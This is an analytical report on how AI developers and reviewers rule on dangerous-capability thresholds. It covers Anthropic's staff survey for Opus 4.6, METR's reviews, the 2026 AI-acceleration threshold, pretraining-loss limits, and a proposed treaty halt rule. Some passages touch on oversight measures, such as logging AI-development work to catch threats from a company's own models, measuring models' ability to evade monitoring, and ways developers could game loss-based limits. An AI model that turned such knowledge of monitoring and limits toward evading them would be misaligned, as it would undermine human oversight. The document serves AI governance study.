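But someone still has to decide whether the model has reached the critical level. Google's list of acceptable risks includes models whose assessment indicates that they have reached no critical level, and models that have reached one but have adequate safeguards. It doesn't include models whose assessment doesn't indicate whether they have reached one. Google may also move the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That makes sense when the first alert was set too low, but a developer under pressure could raise the threshold every time a model reached it. A treaty that used alerts should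 let outsiders decide whether to move the threshold.

### A survey of 16 staff

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to rule on a different threshold, which a model crosses if it can do the entire job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company had built a set of research tasks easier than the whole job, so a model that failed them almost certainly couldn't do the job.

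Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests. In a test of making code run faster, Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours. The model reached 427-fold with an experimental set of tools and 190-fold with the standard set. It fell short when asked to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, passing 66% of the harder checks against a threshold of 90%. But Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had "saturated" most of the automated tests, meaning that they no longer helped to rule the ability out.

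Passing such a test doesn't show that a model has the ability either. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability. If models with the ability pass 99% of the time and models without it pass 95% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to about 21%, whereas a failure would lower it to about 5%. So the panel learns almost nothing from the test once nearly every new model passes.

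Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6 could serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their field after three months of work on the model's tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do so.

Some of the five who gave the more worrying answers had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with them, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

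Staff doubted the model because they reported that it struggled to manage a week of loosely defined work, change its plans when new information came in, and weigh the organisation's priorities. Several nevertheless thought it had enough "raw power" for the job and that its tools were holding it back.

Anthropic ruled that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that the model was in a "gray zone" and that the case for the ruling was weaker than for any earlier model. Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many "likely" answers would have changed the ruling.

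A mistaken no would have done limited damage, because Anthropic did most of what a yes would have required. A yes would have required only ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that Anthropic had found the main dangers of a model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic prepared a report of that kind even though it ruled no.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought the system for reaching that decision had broken down, though he considered every other company's system worse. He also argued that if a model passes every test for an ability, the company should either presume that the model has it or get better tests. Presuming the ability would be too strict when the tests are designed only to rule it out, since a model can pass them all and still be unable to do the job.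 Getting better tests is plainly right, but someone has to build them before the next model arrives.

### METR's review and the "under 50%" box

Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), using some unpublished material from the company. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this.

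METR mainly objected to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 0.1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

The expected-loss rule from the start of this report shows why that matters. Suppose a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false halt, so the decision threshold is 10%. The table gives the expected losses for four estimates that all count as "unlikely".

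| Estimate behind the answer | Expected loss if yes | Expected loss if no | Better ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.18 | No |
| 9% | 0.91 | 0.81 | No |
| 15% | 0.85 | 1.35 | Yes |
| 45% | 0.55 | 4.05 | Yes |

So even 16 ticks in that box would not support a no. "Under 50%" supports a no only if the decision threshold is 50% or higher, which would mean treating a false halt as at least as bad as a missed crossing. METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting staff write in any percentage. If everyone had chosen "under 1%" and meant it, the expected loss would have been below 0.09 for a no and above 0.99 for a yes.

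The follow-up conversations could also have changed the ruling. If "likely" and "already possible" both mean at least 50%, the first-round answers average at least 15.6% (5 × 50 / 16), even if the other eleven all meant zero. A panel that averaged those answers would have ruled yes at a 10% threshold. After the follow-ups, the average could have been almost anything from zero to about 50%, so the panel could not have ruled either way.

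Anthropic had a fair reason to follow up on answers that seemed inconsistent. But it contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, and nobody checked whether some of the other eleven had also misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold. METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It still warned that staff may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

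One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted the missing answer as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say. METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review, but removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

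The survey's wording also favoured a no. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR doubted that staff can judge such things well, based on its own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. A finer scale wouldn't fix that, because if staff understate the probability tenfold, an answer of "under 1%" could mean nearly 10%.

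METR also argued that an AI that ran every experiment and analysed the results, while humans chose the overall direction, would not fully automate research but could still speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous. A panel could therefore correctly rule that a model hasn't crossed the threshold even though the model is dangerous.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had done so in a dangerous field. That record of public use is good evidence, but a halt panel would rarely have it. METR began its official review in March and published in May, whereas a panel ruling on a model in training would have no such record.

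The review wasn't fully independent either, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR wants to limit the veto power in future to removing sensitive details.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic replaced the policy later in February 2026. It gave three main reasons.

Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. In biology, its models now passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave an ambiguous result, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. Anthropic could respond by adding safeguards to its own models, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking governments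 and rival companies to do the same.

Anthropic also said that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a RAND report that described the strongest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

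The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The full list of safeguards for each capability level is now among the industry recommendations. Anthropic also publishes nonbinding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps this structure.

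GovAI, a research organisation, preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. But in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and noted that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Other critics had understood the old policy as a promise to pause if necessary, and saw little value in a promise the company could rewrite before having to keep it.

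Supporters of the change can reply that the policy partly worked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people who first proposed such policies, says an early aim was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic's policy apparently had that effect for ASL-3, but there was not yet evidence that it could hold Anthropic to a requirement the company didn't know how to meet.

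The frameworks now differ in what they require when tests are inconclusive.

| Framework | What brings stronger measures | If tests settle nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Failure to show that the model is far enough below the threshold | Act as though the model has crossed it |
| Anthropic, February 2026 Risk Report, on automated research | Less confidence that the model lacks the ability | Make future Risk Reports more comprehensive |
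| OpenAI, since April 2025 | A model that "reaches" High or Critical | OpenAI chose precaution for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 |
| Google, April 2026 | An alert, then an assessment that the model has reached the level | No entry in the list of acceptable risks |

### Would the default hold if it meant a halt?

For Anthropic's ASL-3 and OpenAI's High thresholds, experts couldn't agree on whether the ability was present. Both companies still acted because the reversed default counts a threshold as met unless tests can rule it out, so hedged wording was enough for a yes.

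A yes was easier to give because a mistaken one would do little harm. Suppose, as before, that a false halt does 1 unit of harm and a missed crossing does 9. Suppose also that unnecessary safeguards do 0.05 units of harm, and that necessary ones prevent two-thirds of the harm from a missed crossing, or 6 units. Safeguards are then worth adding when the probability of a crossing is above 0.05/6.05, or about 0.8%, while a halt needs a probability above 10%. "We can't rule it out" is therefore often a good enough reason to add safeguards but a poor reason to halt.

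Saturated tests widen the gap because testers can no longer use them to clear harmless models. In the table's example, testers can't clear 25 models, only one of which has the ability. The table shows the total loss from treating all 25 alike, under two views of how bad it is to miss a model that has crossed the threshold.

| Policy for all 25 models | Missed crossing costs 9 | Missed crossing costs 99 |
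|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9 | 99 |
| Add safeguards | 4.2 | 34.2 |
| Halt | 24 | 24 |

If the loss from a missed crossing is 9, halting every uncleared model is the worst policy, worse even than doing nothing. If the loss is 99, halting is the best. So a default of yes can be right for a halt, but only if negotiators believe the loss is that high and are prepared to stop many harmless models. They can't justify the default by saying that it worked in company policies.

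The companies' record doesn't show that such a default would survive. Anthropic's 2025 policy did require it to pause training if a model was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security wasn't in place. But Anthropic had the security ready for Opus 4, and expected that it would rarely need the strongest restrictions. At the higher thresholds, where a yes might have required safeguards that nobody knew how to build, it changed the policy first. Competition probably explains much of that, and a treaty that bound every developer would help, though it wouldn't make the tests any clearer.

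Other frameworks also do not require a halt. OpenAI's rules, as quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), require safeguards before release at the High capability level, and during development as well at the Critical level. In 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time" in cybersecurity for its upcoming Astra model. This extends the reasoning used for ChatGPT agent to a threshold that affects training. Under Google's framework, a model that has reached a critical level can continue training if Google considers the security around it adequate.

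A halt would also put much more pressure on the people making the judgments. Anthropic chose whom to survey, how to word the question and which answers to query, when a yes would have had little effect on the company. If a yes had stopped training, a great deal of money would have depended on each of those choices. A treaty should therefore leave them to the panel.

The panel would also need new tests, which are slow to build. Measuring human performance alone would take 3,200 hours of skilled work if two experts attempted each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours. A developer whose training has stopped would gladly pay for new tests, but it would have an incentive to choose ones its model is sure to fail, so the panel should choose the tests and the developer should pay for them.

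## Anthropic's threshold for doubled AI progress in 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had reached a capability threshold in its own safety policy. A day earlier it had published a finding that its newest model had not reached that threshold, and in August it had told the public that its progress still fell short of it.

The threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Although it is numerical, it caused at least as many arguments as the rule about whether a model can do a junior researcher's job, the question behind Anthropic's survey of 16 staff.

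### The wording of the rule

The version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 gives two routes to the threshold. On the first, Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. There are two baselines, and progress must be double both. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations.
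2. It must be "plausible" that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
3. It must seem likely that continuing the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

Nearly every phrase lets some uncertainty in.

| Wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "We determine" | When Anthropic must rule, and what happens if it can't decide |
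| "Observe or expect" | How sure a forecast must be, and how far ahead it may look |
| "The rate we'd expect" without AI | A rate that nobody can measure while AI is helping |
| "Significant" AI contributions | How much help from AI disqualifies a period as a baseline |
| "Plausible" | Whether a 10% chance is enough |
| "Substantially attributable" | Whether AI must account for a quarter of the doubling or most of it |
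| "Seems likely" | How probable further acceleration must be |

The word "plausible" makes a yes easier, because Anthropic doesn't have to show that AI caused the doubling, but "seems likely" makes it harder. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the April version of the policy, which had only the first baseline and required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration. Between April and July, Anthropic therefore made two changes that made the threshold harder to meet. It may have had good reasons, but a treaty would have to stop developers from rewriting a threshold as they approach it.

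The word "double" also needed explaining. An earlier version of the policy described compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI's capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities.

That choice makes a large difference. In Anthropic's example, developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a combined ninefold growth. Doubling that rate fits two years of progress into one, which is 81-fold growth (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years of efficiency gains in one.

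Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends the calculation to researchers' labour, which is only one input to better algorithms because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of the speedup in algorithms. Cotra puts the speedup in algorithms at two to three times, which gives four to nine times for labour, and raises the labour estimate to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. Under the productivity reading, Anthropic would have reached the threshold when its researchers became twice as fast. In informal polls in October 2026, its researchers put their speedup at about twelve times.

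### From "not yet" to yes

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic wrote in the report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

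METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also conceded there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures behind one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

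"Less than 2" was true of 1.97 but nearly useless to a reader, who couldn't tell whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The staff survey had the same fault because it grouped everything from 0.1% to 45% into one category.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had crossed the threshold by then. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards no. The two views are consistent, because something can be plausible and still be less likely than not. But a treaty that required a yes whenever a crossing was plausible would produce a different ruling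 here from one that required a yes only when a crossing was probable.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR staff had spent eleven weeks, from August to October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose after that.

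*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects two earlier estimates from Anthropic's system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models. The table lists them alongside METR's.

| Estimate | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card, about six weeks before METR's study | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku system card, without the latest internal models | About 1.7 |
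| METR's main estimate, with internal models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, under other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | Around 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

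If METR's main interval is read as a probability distribution, the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is about 40%. That reading is generous, both for the reason Dethier gives about classical statistics and because the interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of method. On that reading, a decision threshold of 10% would have led to a yes and a threshold of 50% to a no, but Anthropic's policy sets neither.

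The other two conditions were easier to meet. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. That guess was very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share, but the policy requires only plausibility. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

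Anthropic's prospectus was changing during the same two weeks. Zinner compares its three versions:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it in the past. This version also contained the statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

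Nothing in the public record shows what settled the matter between 2 and 10 November.

### A yes for the company and a no for the model

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The company did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On the first route, it found that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers.

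In the prospectus, Anthropic explained that it had made the next day's ruling "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It expressly excluded its observations of current models. The policy allows this because either observing or expecting a doubling is enough. If progress is now running at 1.9 times the baseline and Anthropic forecasts 2.3 times for the spring, the ruling would be yes for the company even though it would be no for today's model.

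It is odd to ask whether one model has met this threshold, because only a series of models has a rate of progress. This would matter a great deal if the threshold triggered a halt. If the ruling were that future models will probably improve too fast, someone would have to decide whether to stop the current training run, the next one, or every run at the company. Anthropic's policy doesn't need to specify this because a yes ruling doesn't stop any training.

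Zinner defends the use of forecasts by arguing that benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. The delay matters more as progress speeds up. If the pace doubles in January and a panel wants six months of scores before it rules, the developer will have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace by July. A panel that waited for the trend to become unmistakable would nearly always rule late.

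The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. In its filing, Anthropic doesn't identify the future models or state how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts of future models' scores, the kind of evidence the ruling of 10 November relied on.

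Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since speeding up rivals would defeat the purpose of tracking the pace of progress. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said they left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report.

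A halt panel with legal access could read the forecasts confidentially. It would face METR's problem in reverse, because it would have to use evidence it couldn't publish to justify stopping a company's training.

Anthropic disclosed some data later, on 4 December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosures, describes three internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. That fits an expectation of rapid progress, but one data point cannot show whether the rate has doubled.

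### What the yes required

Anthropic did not have to stop or slow anything. The policy lists what the company plans to do at this threshold:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI-development work and use AI to search them for threats, including from its own staff and models
- examine its models systematically for dangerous behaviour
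- make its internal testers better at defeating its safeguards than the outsiders in its bug-bounty programme
- report on all of this, with review by at least one external party

Some of this work had started long before the ruling. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April.

The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much tougher. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor its own insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic treats these recommendations as goals and does not commit to meeting them on its own. It also reserves the right to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but does not oblige itself to pause.

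In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it was "evaluating the implications" of the ruling and still assessing the data. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, so the ruling that AI progress was set to double reached the public through a document for investors.

As with the safeguards for Opus 4, a mistaken yes would have done little harm, so the episode is weak evidence about how a developer would behave if saying "expect" could force it to stop training. Forecasts of AI progress vary enough that a company in that position could lower its own without lying.

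### A formula for the pace of progress

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that would remove most of this judgment. They first note that OpenAI and Anthropic define acceleration differently. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained "for several months". Anthropic's is double the pace, which Anterola and colleagues take to mean over a year.

The two can be made to agree. Let r be the progress that developers normally make in a year. A year at double the pace yields 2r, which is r more than usual. Progress at five times the pace for m months is ahead of normal by

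(5r − r) × m/12 = r × m/3

which equals r when m is 3. So "several months" has to mean three. Anterola and colleagues take the fivefold version as the minimum that every company should be able to accept, since it triggers later. Under their rule, a developer has crossed the threshold when

(new score − old score) / (years between releases) ≥ 5 × baseline rate

and the two releases are at least three months apart. Scores come from a capability index, and the baseline is a company's rate of improvement over a fixed earlier period. The period has to stay fixed, because a baseline that rose with the trend might never show a break.

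The test case for the rule is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 with a score of 161. The baseline is the rise from Claude 3 Opus (122) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (138) over 357 days, or 16.4 points a year.

| | Compared with Opus 4.5 | Compared with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier score | 145 | 152 |
| Days between releases | 134 | 61 |
| Gain in points per year | 43.6 | 53.9 |
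| Multiple of the baseline | 2.66 | 3.29 |

Only the comparison with Opus 4.5 counts, because Opus 4.6 came out less than three months earlier. With either comparison, the result is below 5, so the ruling is no, but it would be yes if the rule required only a factor of 2.

One advantage of the formula is that anyone with the scores can repeat the calculation, and no official has to interpret "plausible". But the two companies' thresholds match only at those speeds and durations. A developer that moved at three times the normal pace for six months would also be r ahead, since (3r − r) × 6/12 = r, but it would never trigger the rule, and neither would a developer that moved at 4.9 times the normal pace for several years.

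A rule could instead count the points a developer has gained beyond its trend, which would be more useful than reporting that 2.66 is less than 5. In the 134 days after Opus 4.5, the baseline predicts a gain of 6 points, and Anthropic gained 16. By April it was 10 points ahead of its trend, about 60% of the 16.4-point lead that a full year at double the pace would produce.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The formula doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, though they argue that unusually fast progress might deserve a response whatever the cause. The formula also measures past progress, because a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help. A company could also delay a release to lower its apparent rate of progress, so auditors would need to know when models became available internally.

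The harder problem is the scale used to measure progress. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no interval scale, which is a scale where each extra point always represents the same amount of improvement. Degrees Celsius form such a scale for temperature. Without one, "twice as fast" has no fixed meaning. If three models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 130, the yearly gain doubled from 10 points to 20. Another index could rank the models in the same order but score them 100, 110 and 120, which would show no acceleration.

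METR got its range of 1.1 to 2.9 by varying its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. More data from the same benchmarks may not be enough to tell them apart. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

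Negotiators could still write one index, one baseline period and one method of analysis into the treaty. Other choices would be equally defensible, but as with IARC's table, the parties would have chosen before they knew whom the choice would affect.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

On 22 November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a different measure. He called for "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower score is better.

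This has two advantages as a halt trigger. A developer can follow the loss during training, so it could stop a run at the limit instead of discovering months later that it had gone too far. Nobody has to judge whether a model is like a junior researcher.

OpenAI also published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes a sharp break in early 2026, when OpenAI's loss went from falling by about 0.022 a year to falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. That would exceed even the fivefold limit if the formula used loss. The sevenfold figure can't be compared directly with METR's 1.9, which concerns another company, but it shows how much the size of an acceleration can depend on the measure used.

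In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss because it leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives the examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The OpenAI models diverge even more.

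| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. If the dangerous score had been 145, the rule would have halted GPT-4.5 unnecessarily and missed o3's crossing. GPT-4o and o1 have equal loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points, which is nearly a year's progress at the baseline pace in Anterola and colleagues' calculation.

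(The list also shows how fragile that calculation is. Anterola and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 138 points, and Kaplan gives it 140. With 140 in the baseline and nothing else changed, 2.66 becomes 2.37. Anthropic may have recalculated the whole index since, in which case the other scores would move too.)

Kaplan also objected that developers can shift the number by arranging training differently or changing the format of the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss subtler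 ones, and it isn't always clear what counts as cheating.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. Progress could then speed up suddenly if the limit lapsed or one company broke it. They still support the proposal as a start, because even a temporary delay provides extra time and developers could amend the standard later. Each lab now measures loss on its own code, a problem they think a third party could solve fairly easily by building a shared test set.

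Pachocki had acknowledged several of these weaknesses himself, including the missing link between loss and any test that people could act on. His limit also has a second condition, reaching the milestone for understanding and monitoring AI, which can't be judged from a loss curve. Larsen and colleagues note that he names nobody to rule on whether it has been met. A loss limit therefore makes it easier to decide when to stop, but not when to restart.

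Anthropic prefers to combine three measures: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The combination would be harder to game, but the third measure is hard to estimate. After eleven weeks of access, METR could say only that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of very roughly 2, and AI's share of that speedup was a separate and even less certain guess.

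Computing power is easier to measure than any of these, but it has become a poor guide. According to 机器之心, McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. The FRONTIER Act's halt power applies only above that number.

### Disputes about evidence and disputes about wording

Some of the disagreement was about facts. Nobody knew how much of the acceleration came from AI, or whether gains on tasks with clear answers carry over to open-ended research. More access and time would help answer both questions. Outsiders also disagreed with insiders partly because Anthropic had withheld the evidence, and a panel with a right to see it would remove that source of disagreement.

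In the dispute over July, by contrast, METR and Anthropic's researchers had much the same figures, and most of them leaned the same way. Anthropic published "not yet" and METR published "plausible" because the policy didn't specify how probable a doubling had to be. If it had required a yes whenever the probability of a doubling was above 10%, both would have had to say whether it was, and a central estimate just under 2 would have made a no very hard to defend.

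The findings of 9 and 10 November differ only because the rule accepts expected progress as well as observed progress. A treaty could remove the ambiguity by requiring a separate ruling on each and setting a date and a minimum probability for the forecast.

The choice of baseline could matter more than either, and it has received much less attention. The policy compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. That could mean the old trend, in which case METR's figure of 1.9 is nearly enough, or it could mean the rate at which Anthropic would be progressing today if its researchers had no AI.

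On METR's rough figures, the speedup over the old pace differs from the speedup over the pace without AI. If the old pace is 1 and the current pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72, so without AI the pace would be 1.18. The current pace is about 1.6 times that (1.9/1.18). With the same 80% share, Anthropic would have to reach about 2.67 times its old pace to be twice as fast as it would be without AI.

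The policy's second condition is that AI plausibly caused the doubling. This requirement would add little if the first condition already compared progress with a world without AI, which suggests that Anthropic meant a doubling relative to the old trend. But a developer trying to avoid a halt would argue for the no-AI baseline, and better benchmarks wouldn't prove that reading wrong.

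## How the cases compare, and a halt rule worked through with numbers

Anthropic's policy didn't specify how probable a doubling had to be, and most of the other cases have the same gap.

| Case | Who grades the evidence | Who rules | Decision threshold | If the evidence is inconclusive | What a yes leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC reports | Author teams | Nobody | None | Lower confidence, or no likelihood term | Nothing directly |
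| International AI Safety Report | Its writers, without a scale | Nobody | None | The writers describe the disagreement | Nothing directly |
| US endangerment finding, 2009 | IPCC and American scientific bodies | EPA's Administrator | "May reasonably be anticipated" | EPA must say so and give reasons | Emission standards for new vehicles |
| IARC | Working group | The same group, using a table | Fixed combinations of grades | "Not classifiable" | Nothing directly |
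| WHO emergencies | Emergency Committee | Director-General | A definition without a number | The Director-General still decides | Non-binding recommendations |
| EU alerts | Scientific panel | Majority of the panel, then the AI Office | "Reason to suspect" | No alert, or the office closes it | Possible investigation |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Verifiers and the Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce | "Preliminary determination" | The order lapses within 45 days | Pause of up to 45 days |
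| Anthropic's weapons threshold, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Failure to show that a crossing is unlikely | Counts as a yes | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold, 2026 | Anthropic, with METR reviewing | Anthropic | "Observe or expect" a doubling | Not specified | Security research and reports |

None of these thresholds is a probability. Uncertain evidence still led to a yes when an official had to decide, as with mpox, or when a default supplied the company's answer, as with Anthropic's weapons threshold. The findings stayed hedged where nobody had to answer yes or no.

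Only one rule defaults to yes, and a yes under that rule has minor consequences. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's finding that eight of twelve published company policies include conditions for halting development. But neither of the company rulings in the table led to a halt.

### Seven parts of a rule

A treaty could fill these gaps with a rule like this:

1. Capability: with a fixed budget of computing power and no human help, the model can train a new model that beats it on tests named in the treaty.
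2. Decision threshold: the ruling is yes if the probability that the model has this ability is above 10%. The treaty's parties set this figure before any model comes up for review.
3. Estimates: each of twelve panel members writes down a probability, with reasons.
4. Pooling: a formula in the treaty turns the twelve numbers into one.
5. Deadline: the panel rules within 30 days of getting access to the model.
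6. Default ruling: the answer is yes if the panel misses the deadline or the developer withholds access.
7. Review date: every ruling lapses after 90 days unless the panel renews it with new estimates. This applies to a no as well, because a model in training keeps improving.

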